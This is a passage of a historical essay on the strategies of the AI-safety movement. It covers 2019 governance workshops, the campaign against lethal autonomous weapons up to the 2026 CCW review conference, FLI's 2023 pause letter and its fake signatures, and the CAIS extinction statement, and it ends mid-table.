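Participants in the strategy workshop role-played different futures and considered, for example, what to advise "Bob", the head of a company trying to build AGI. Cussins (2019) reported in *Strategy Workshop Summary* that they felt they had too few tools even when playing someone very powerful, and that poor coordination made it hard to act decisively. Channels for monitoring and communication helped. Participants also found that global players had good reasons to cooperate, although volunteers at a conference on beneficial AGI were probably more cooperative than real governments would be.

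The main conference had three themes, which were destination (what sort of future people want), technical safety, and strategy and governance. In FLI's timetable, the talks, panels and debates on technical safety add up to about four and a quarter hours, including general discussion of how AGI might come about. Those on strategy and governance add up to about three hours and forty minutes, and those on destination to about three and a half hours. In 2015 FLI had kept law and ethics for the last morning, but in 2019 it held sessions on strategy or governance on each of the three days of talks. The speakers, who included staff of the Chinese technology company Tencent and academics from Beijing, discussed races between developers and cooperation between countries.

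FLI had surveyed the participants and held panels on the questions that divided them most. A twenty-minute panel on "Should we build superintelligence?" had speakers from Peking University, the Future of Humanity Institute, Google Brain and the engineering association IEEE. So people in the movement already disagreed about whether to build superintelligence more than six years before FLI called for a prohibition. Other panels debated who or what should be in control, and whether AGI should be conscious.

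On the last morning, a panel of people from Yale, the Future Society, the Future of Humanity Institute and Tencent spent half an hour on which laws, institutions and agreements the world needed. Everyone then voted electronically on which action items should come first. Cussins lists ten proposals from the strategy workshop:

- specialised conferences;
- anonymous markets for whistleblowing;
- new stories about AI in the media;
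- ways for AI organisations to show that people can trust them;
- a common framework for judging companies' social responsibility;
- machine learning for social science and civic projects;
- private regulators as part of a new system of governance;
- early successes in AI policy that would also help with more advanced systems;
- better documentation of how models perform and what effects they have;
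- shared ground between different countries' AI policies.

Cussins concluded that a safe path to AGI would require "some degree of institutional change". But most of the proposals on the list are for experts, companies or officials to carry out. The one on media stories comes closest to a public campaign, and none would pause or ban any AI system.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies new technology, also held yearly AGI strategy meetings. According to its *Published Report of 2019 AGI Strategy Meeting* (2019), participants drafted policy scenarios in 2017, discussed coordination between the United States and China in 2018, and worked on concrete strategies for cooperation in 2019.

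### Expertise and pressure

The main objection to studying governance before campaigning is that experts can get meetings with officials but can't make them act. Even when good research supports a rule, a minister may agree that it would be wise and still drop it because companies object and no voter has asked for it.

The institutes were also close to the companies they might have had to criticise. When GovAI announced it would leave Oxford, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies impartially. GovAI replied that it had not yet decided how to manage such conflicts, but that it expected staff with a clear conflict of interest to step aside from the decision and was aiming for a board without an industry majority. It also described most of its policy work so far as cautious, and said it had seldom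 judged whether there should be more or less regulation. This caution may have reassured companies and officials, but it also limited how much pressure GovAI could put on anyone to regulate.

The institutes reply that this caution is useful. Officials are more likely to consult people who have no cause to promote, and CSET's design depended on that. CSER, the Cambridge centre, counted its conversations with policymakers among its main forms of impact and thought they gave it a chance to "reframe" the debate. People trained in this work may also become decision-makers later. In 2019 Open Philanthropy did not want to press for regulation either, because it feared bad regulation more than slow regulation. By 2021 GovAI was giving policymakers more concrete advice, partly because they were increasingly trying to regulate AI.

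This answer is strongest if there is plenty of time. If there is little, a government may have to act before the people being trained are senior enough to influence it. The research was also slower than its supporters might have hoped. In 2025 David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who had been at the 2019 meeting, helped run a workshop on life after AGI. He said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision". He worried that the workshop would make it seem that experts were calmly handling the situation. If he was right, experts working quietly could even reduce the pressure on governments by reassuring people who ought to be worried.

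Dafoe's reading of history gives some support to both sides. He and the historian Waqar Zaidi had studied past attempts at international control of powerful technology. Dafoe's 2019 slides list their lessons, including that scientists can be politically powerful, that radical proposals are possible and that "Public sphere is crucial". He also quoted the physicist Leo Szilard on his 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Szilard's view is a good argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but it applies to campaigning as well as to research, and the campaign against autonomous weapons had already begun.

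## The case for public campaigns and treaties, as tried on autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a ban before armies came to depend on them. A government that has bought a weapon and planned around it has more to lose from a treaty than one that hasn't, so the best time to ask is early. But that is also when officials are most likely to dismiss the weapons as science fiction. Scientists were useful allies because they could say with authority that the weapons were feasible, and could refuse to build them.

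Earlier campaigns against weapons had worked. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson in a letter that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969. Britain helped to start the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention, as Russell (2022) recounts in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 1995, before armies had begun to use blinding lasers widely, governments banned them by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. When the CCW's members could not agree to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada and other countries negotiated a separate ban and signed it in 1997,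 though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

Some of these precedents are less encouraging than others. Nixon gave up biological weapons because he thought their spread would hurt his own country, and armies probably lost little by giving up blinding lasers. But autonomous weapons could give armies speed and numbers, so campaigners had to persuade the strongest armies that they would be safer without weapons they wanted.

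### Russell in Geneva and the 2015 letter

The campaign against autonomous weapons began outside the beneficial-AI movement. Human Rights Watch asked Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, to support it in February 2013, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first talks on the subject in 2014. Russell's first idea was a professional code that would forbid computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

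In 2015 Stuart Russell addressed the CCW meeting in Geneva as an expert on AI. He compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program, in which a person presses the start button but does not choose the moves. The person who launches such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners had said these weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years, but Russell's colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops".

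The American and British delegations argued that automated targeting would be more precise and so protect civilians. Russell replied that this assumed armies would use the new weapons much as they used piloted drones. If more countries and armed groups used them, more often and against more kinds of target, more civilians could die even if each strike were more accurate. He came to think that both sides paid too much attention to accuracy. Human Rights Watch, for example, had warned that robots might shoot children carrying toy guns.

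Russell's own argument was about scale. Each piloted drone needs someone to fly it, but a few people could launch as many autonomous weapons as they could buy. He imagined quadcopters smaller than a tin of shoe polish, each carrying three grams of explosive, with a million packed into one shipping container. They would be a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and he hoped powerful countries would fear them for the same reason Nixon had feared biological weapons. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked his talk, but the Americans and British did not, and he suspected they wanted to keep their military superiority.

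That July, Russell and Toby Walsh announced the open letter against autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed, and the number later reached 4,667. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the signatories feared an arms race that would make these weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so any significant military power could mass-produce them and some would reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". As researchers, they also worried that AI weapons might cause a "major public backlash against AI" and prevent the field from benefiting society.

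A commentator at Stanford CIS thought the letter was significant because so many signatories were among those who knew the most about AI and robotics. Their knowledge is good evidence that someone could build the weapons, but weaker evidence about how armies would use them or whether a treaty would hold. An expert on military policy soon challenged Russell on those last two points.

### Slaughterbots and its critic

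By 2017 Russell thought that campaigners were failing to explain the danger. A senior official at the US Defense Department had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent machine in the *Terminator* films, but Russell had never been worried about that. As he told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he wrote a one-page outline for a film, and FLI paid a production company to make it.

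In the eight-minute film *Slaughterbots*, the head of an arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, and uses it to blow open a dummy's skull. Unidentified attackers then use such drones against the US Congress and university students. The film was first shown at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017, and the Future of Life Institute says it has been viewed over 100 million times. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

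Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, according to Crowder (2018), in *Don’t fear the robopocalypse*. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film worked very well as a "piece of propaganda" but that as an argument for a ban it "fails miserably". He agreed that the technology existed. His objection was to four assumptions in the film, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes:

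- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He also said terrorists could already get the technology. If so, a ban on military versions would not take it away from them.

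Russell and his co-authors replied with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. In the extracts reposted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they argue that weapons needing no individual supervision are potentially weapons of mass destruction, whatever anyone intends, because a few people can launch them in unlimited numbers. They also note that a small anti-personnel drone, the Switchblade, was already in mass production, but its 0.6-metre wingspan makes it much larger than the drone in the film.

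Russell had already answered some of Scharre's other points in his interview with Crowder. He said he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm, though he had no access to classified work. He partly agreed with Scharre about terrorists. In his view, anyone making only a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, and autonomy becomes necessary only for attacks with tens of thousands. He therefore saw mass production as the main threat, and thought a treaty could limit it even if it could not stop a determined group from building a few drones. He gave the example of chemical weapons, whose recipes anyone can find online. The Chemical Weapons Convention still keeps large quantities off the market, partly by requiring companies to check their customers and report large orders.

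Russell was right that the weapons were feasible, but the mass production that Scharre doubted has yet to appear in public. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu drones, each about the size of a dinner plate, autonomously hunting retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, three years after the Russian ambassador had said such weapons were decades away. Choussat (2026) argues that most of the technology for the film's weapon now exists, including fist-sized airframes and software that can track people. But three years after the film, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested they were harder to build or less useful than campaigners claimed. In November 2026, activists still reported only limited use of armed drones that strike independently, according to WFTV's *Nations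 agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

### The pledge and the later campaign

In July 2018 the campaigners tried a method that did not depend on governments. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised not to support or take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and asked governments for laws against them. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when the institute announced the pledge, including Google DeepMind, its head Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The pledge did not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons.

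Tegmark said the signers were "shifting from talk to action". The pledge was a firmer commitment than the Asilomar principles, because each signer promised not to do something specific. But it has no inspections or penalties, and it does not bind arms manufacturers that never signed. It might make these weapons harder to build by keeping some skilled people away, but an army can still build them if it finds enough willing engineers.

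In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. They considered banning only small weapons by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge. Russian diplomats had won a similar ban in 1868, when the St Petersburg Declaration outlawed exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Such a limit could prevent mass attacks by swarms while leaving the major powers their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought it would be better than nothing, but he worried that countries would then accept that machines may choose whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons. He believed the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they were morally simple.

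FLI launched a formal campaign in August 2020 with a policy position and a series of blog posts. It released a sequel, *Slaughterbots - if human: kill()*, in December 2021 and counted over 10 million viewers. In 2024 it started a newsletter and a database of autonomous weapons. Jaan Tallinn gave the opening speech at an intergovernmental conference on the subject in Vienna that April.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

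The CCW's members make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. Their group of governmental experts first met in November 2017 and agreed to keep talking. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, supported a ban. France and Germany proposed a non-binding declaration that people must keep meaningful control over lethal attacks, but the proposal gained little momentum. In December 2017, Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than 50%.

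Supporters suffered a larger setback at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021). The United States had called that year for a non-binding code of conduct instead.

Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, although resolutions are not binding. In November 2023, 164 states backed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross had just asked for a treaty by 2026. The CCW's members extended their talks to 2026 but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer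 Robots suspected that some members wanted the long extension to keep the work out of the Assembly.

The experts made progress on a text. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of it (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and by August 2026 the coalition counted more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, having agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether the instrument would be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) considered the report significantly watered down.

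In October, 163 states in the Assembly voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). The number of states in favour had hardly changed since 2023, but the demand was stronger. The previous year's resolution had only asked the experts to work towards finishing their text "with a view to future negotiation".

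The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats argued through the last night over a few words. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate".

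The conference ended on 21 November. Its members gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross said countries had missed an opportunity. Tegmark complained that they thought it "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Russell's ten years will end in December 2027, before the new talks are due to finish.

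The campaigners therefore have the support of most of the world's governments and the outline of an agreement, but no treaty. Several of the countries holding out are leading arms producers, so a large majority in the Assembly is a poor measure of how close the campaign is to stopping production. Some observers and former military officials want governments to consider negotiating outside the CCW, as they did on landmines. That could produce a treaty sooner, and disapproval might restrain even countries that stayed out, though the treaty would not legally bind them.

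It is also hard to say how much the movement contributed. Human Rights Watch and its partners had raised the subject with governments before FLI became involved. The letter and films brought it far more publicity, and picture editors began to illustrate articles with stills from *Slaughterbots* instead of Terminators. By 2022, 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed the weapons in a poll that Russell cites, but he does not claim that the film persuaded them. There is also no good evidence that it changed any government's vote.

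### The same methods for general AI

From March 2023, FLI applied several of these methods to general-purpose AI. The table compares them, with signature counts from FLI's pages.

| Method | Autonomous weapons | General AI since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert letter | 2015 letter (34,378 signatures) | 2023 letter for a pause (31,810) and 2025 Statement on Superintelligence (134,015) |
| Promise by the signers | 2018 pledge (5,218) | No clear equivalent |
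| Short film | *Slaughterbots* (2017) and its sequel (2021) | *Artificial Escalation* (2023), on AI in nuclear weapons systems |
| Broad coalition | Stop Killer Robots and allied governments | Joint letter with the youth network Encode Justice (2023); campaign against deepfakes with an actors' union and a Christian group (2024) |
| Treaty | A binding protocol to the CCW | A prohibition on superintelligence, with no established treaty forum |

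FLI reused the open letter most directly, and its coalitions grew to include people with no connection to AI research. The film about nuclear weapons was a smaller step, since its subject was still military. In its later AI letters, FLI mainly asks companies or governments to act, and does not ask signers to promise to give up their own work. Few people who signed the 2018 pledge were building weapons, so they gave up little by keeping it. A similar promise about frontier models would require many of the best-qualified signers to leave their jobs. The nearest equivalent is a responsible scaling policy, but the developer that adopts one also writes its conditions and can change them.

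A campaign on frontier AI can also make progress without a treaty, because the models come mainly from private companies, which a government can regulate by national law without waiting for 127 others to agree. A weapons treaty requires governments to restrain themselves, since they are the ones buying the weapons. But competition between countries gives a government reason to hesitate over regulating AI too, much as the United States and Russia have hesitated in Geneva.

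Campaigners against autonomous weapons also started with a forum and a body of law. Humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) provided the forum and had protocols on particular weapons. International law has no equally established rules on training AI models, so campaigners who want to restrict training have to argue for a forum as well as for rules.

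The largest difference between a weapons ban and a pause in AI training is how much useful work each would stop. Russell repeatedly said he did not want to ban AI, or even all military uses of it, and that AI experts did not see a weapons treaty as a threat to their research. A chemist can support a ban on nerve gas and still make medicines. Developers of a frontier model cannot separate its uses so easily, because the model that might become dangerous may also write software or help with medical research. A pause in training would delay those benefits and stop work that some of the signatories do for a living.

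## The two public statements of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March of that year, called mainly for such a pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence on the risk that AI could cause human extinction, without proposing a specific remedy. A person can fear extinction and still oppose a pause, and many of the experts who signed the pause letter turned out not to expect extinction.

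### The demand for a pause

The letter opens with one of the Asilomar principles, that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. FLI thought this was not happening, and described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. It said the time had come for two measures that OpenAI had written might be important "at some point": independent review before training new systems, and limits on how fast the most advanced developers increased their computing power.

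Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the developers could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

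OpenAI had released GPT-4 a couple of weeks earlier. Only a few companies could train anything larger, so almost everyone else in AI could have carried on as before. People could also have kept using existing systems. But the letter does not define "more powerful". FLI later suggested setting a threshold for the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers considered a good guide to a model's power, but it proposed no number. Other developers would also have needed to know how much computation GPT-4 had taken to tell whether their next model was over the limit.

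A limit on training runs would miss some dangerous work. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues and that FLI had "totally left out", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). The limit would also weaken with time. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said he expected people to match GPT-4 eventually with far less hardware, citing the human brain, which does comparably difficult things on about 20 watts. If he was right, developers could train increasingly powerful models without crossing a fixed threshold.

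FLI wrote that new rules and institutions would undoubtedly take longer than six months, but hoped that companies would at least use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. It also thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But the letter also set a stricter condition, in bold type and with no date, that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Nobody in 2023 had a method that could justify such confidence about much more capable systems, so a signatory could have read the letter as a call for a half-year delay or for a halt of unknown length.

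FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable because it believed that developers would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up with their rivals, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. The letter does not explain who would verify the pause or how. Tegmark later suggested that governments could begin by requiring chip companies to know who their big customers are, since few companies make the necessary chips and the data centres that use them are large enough to detect from space. This would help governments find the data centres, but they would still need a way to learn what the owners were training.

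The clause about governments was a large change from FLI's mild letter of 2015. FLI did not name a government, a law or a length for the moratorium. It listed precedents, including human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes, on which society had already "hit pause". It also pointed to the scientists who stopped their recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and then agreed, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, on rules for resuming them. FLI credits those rules with helping biotechnology to advance. The case shows that researchers can pause their work and resume it under supervision, but the AI companies of 2023 had products to sell and rivals close behind, so they would probably have lost more by stopping.

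Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute refused to sign the letter because he thought FLI was asking for too little, although the institute's executive director, Nate Soares, did sign.

### The work planned for the pause

During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit and oversee them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is close to the standard of proof in a criminal trial, though FLI did not describe what evidence would meet it. Developers were also to work with policymakers on at least seven things:

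- new regulatory authorities for AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and similar methods for recognising AI-generated material and tracing leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm caused by AI;
- robust public funding for technical safety research;
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

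FLI was asking for more research, and for governments to help pay for it. It wanted developers to focus their research on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Much of this was already on the research agenda that Russell and his colleagues published in 2016. Governments could afford to spend far more on such work than FLI had. The only work FLI wanted to stop was the training of ever larger models.

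Some safety researchers, including those at Anthropic, wanted larger models for their work, so a pause could have delayed some safety research too. A six-month pause would hardly have mattered, because GPT-4 was new and researchers still had plenty to learn about it, but a pause of several years would have been a more serious obstacle.

### Signatures and false names

FLI dated the letter 22 March, and the press reported it a week later. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Kahn (2023), and more than 1,800 by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. It said the signatories included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors.

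The best-known signatories were Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Three DeepMind researchers signed, including Victoria Krakovna, who had helped found FLI. Fortune (2023) reported that no one from OpenAI had signed by 30 March.

Some of the signatures were fake. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list before the official release. Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop. FLI's Anthony Aguirre said that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that the list also included Chinese president Xi Jinping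 and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

FLI explained that before the letter was ready to be published widely, someone had shared it on social media and people had maliciously added false names. It stopped displaying new signatures until its staff could catch up on checking them, and said it had individually verified the names near the top. Checking emails could have avoided much of the trouble. A LessWrong user commenting on *FLI open letter* estimated that this would delay prominent signatures by 6 to 48 hours and preserve people's trust in the list.

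Several people working in AI told Gorrell privately that they were shocked by some of the names, and that they did not trust the list because it was "basically impossible to vet". This overstates the problem, since a Reuters reporter confirmed Musk's signature and Tegmark vouched for Bengio's and Harari's. The number of signatures is still a poor measure of expert opinion, because signing required no expertise.

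Four experts whose research FLI had cited in its footnotes also objected to the use of their work. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose 2021 paper on language models is the first reference, replied that FLI was drawing attention away from harm AI was already doing.

### Why experts signed

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and almost every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. People without time for an interview could fill in an online form. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads, and the interviewees came from five continents. Each of them read and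 approved the way the paper presented their views. The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed, and its figure of more than 50,000 signatures is far above FLI's own count.

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anyone who signed would expect one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the text, Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

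They all signed because they thought companies were developing AI too fast, but they hoped to influence different people. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was counting on regulators because he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy for the letter to draw public attention to the risks even if nobody paused.

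Most did not share FLI's fear of a catastrophe that could end human control of the world. They talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Many were also disturbed that companies were releasing systems nobody understood, which Winfield called "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not simply build one and let the public try it.

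James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to pursue it. Russell and his colleagues had used a similarly small chance to argue only for a modest research budget.

The respondents disagreed about remedies too, although none would have left AI entirely to the free market. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, wanted to restrict public access to the largest models. Vardi and two others mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Barto wanted to regulate industry strongly without inhibiting research.

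About three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute, and those with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when no company had paused, so some signatories may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been. FLI had also approached many of these experts personally before publication, and the thousands who signed later may have had other reasons. But Tegmark, who organised the letter, likewise told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause.

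### What developers did in the six months

On 13 April Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He said an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that it was. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter and said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. OpenAI may therefore have been doing roughly what FLI wanted for a while, but it had made no commitment to the other developers and nobody outside the company could check.

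In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced PaLM 2 and more than 25 products and features that used it. He said that a more advanced model, Gemini, was "still in training" (Google (2023)). If Google meant Gemini to be more powerful than GPT-4, it was doing the work that FLI had asked it to stop.

In September Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) concluded that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". Musk later founded an AI company, xAI, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. His signature on the pause letter is therefore poor evidence that he was willing to stop if his rivals did not.

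Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping. FLI had foreseen this and had therefore asked governments to step in, but none imposed a moratorium. Reiner believed the letter had slowed the companies a little, though he admitted it was impossible to know.

Tegmark said the letter still achieved his main aim, which was to make it legitimate to discuss slowing down. Before it, he said, people had been afraid to do so in case others called them "Luddite scaremongers". Jaan Tallinn, another of FLI's founders, had supported the letter to make experts' fears known. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) also concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT only the year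 before and millions of people were seeing for the first time what such systems could do.

Neither the organiser nor most of the experts interviewed expected a pause, so the lack of one is weak evidence about whether a pause is possible. The companies faced no penalty for ignoring the letter, so a law with penalties would be a much better test.

When the six months ended, FLI called for regulation instead of another six-month pause. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called for governments to register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems, and license their deployment only after developers had proved them safe. Tegmark compared this to the approval of new medicines. The rules would in effect pause some systems until their developers could show they were safe. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed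 the letter, complained that there had been "lots of photo opportunities" since March but not enough action.

Tegmark also thought there was less time than before. In September 2023 he cited a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026. He said he did not know when it would come, but that leaders of AI companies and senior researchers he talked to now spoke of one or two years instead of decades.

### One sentence about extinction

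CAIS published its 22-word statement on 30 May. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, kept the statement short because readers of a longer one can miss the main message and "people might object to small details", as he explained in Meyer (2023), *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. Vardi, for example, had signed FLI's longer letter while disagreeing with almost every line, so his signature alone didn't show what he believed. A single sentence makes it much clearer what each person has accepted. Hendrycks also left out any policy, and hoped the statement would lead people to think about which policies could reduce the risk.

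The Center for AI Safety explains in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who worries privately may keep quiet for fear of seeming foolish to colleagues, even if most of them have the same worry. A public list of respected signatories lets them all learn at once that others share it.

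Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, executives from Microsoft, AI professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta signed. CAIS confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, which FLI had failed to do at first.

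The signatures are good evidence that fear of extinction was no longer confined to people outside the field. Officials who had thought of it as science fiction now knew that the people building the most capable systems took it seriously. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the online forum post announcing the statement, its organisers wrote that they hoped to make extinction risk an acceptable subject for public debate. One signatory later wrote there that it was the most important statement on AI risk so far, and that they almost always showed it in talks to government officials and business leaders. A supporter's testimony shows how people used the statement, but does not prove that it changed anyone's mind.

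This kind of agreement is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign the same sentence as someone who puts it at 50%, and they may also disagree about whether the danger is five or fifty years away.

The statement is even less specific about what to do. Governments try to prevent nuclear war by negotiating treaties and inspecting each other's weapons, but also by building more weapons to deter an attack. They prepare for pandemics with research, vaccines and disease surveillance. A signatory could therefore have wanted a ban on advanced AI, a larger research budget, or a careful company to reach superintelligence before a careless one. Five weeks after the statement, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, a research programme that involved no pause. Hendrycks wanted an international effort as great as the one to prevent nuclear war,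 but signatories did not have to agree with him.

Meyer suspected that this vagueness attracted the company heads because it let them make their technology seem powerful without accepting any limit on what they did next. That may be true of some executives, but it is a poor explanation of why Bengio signed, since he had already signed a letter that would have limited them.

### Who signed which

The table shows where some prominent people stood by the end of May 2023.

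| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
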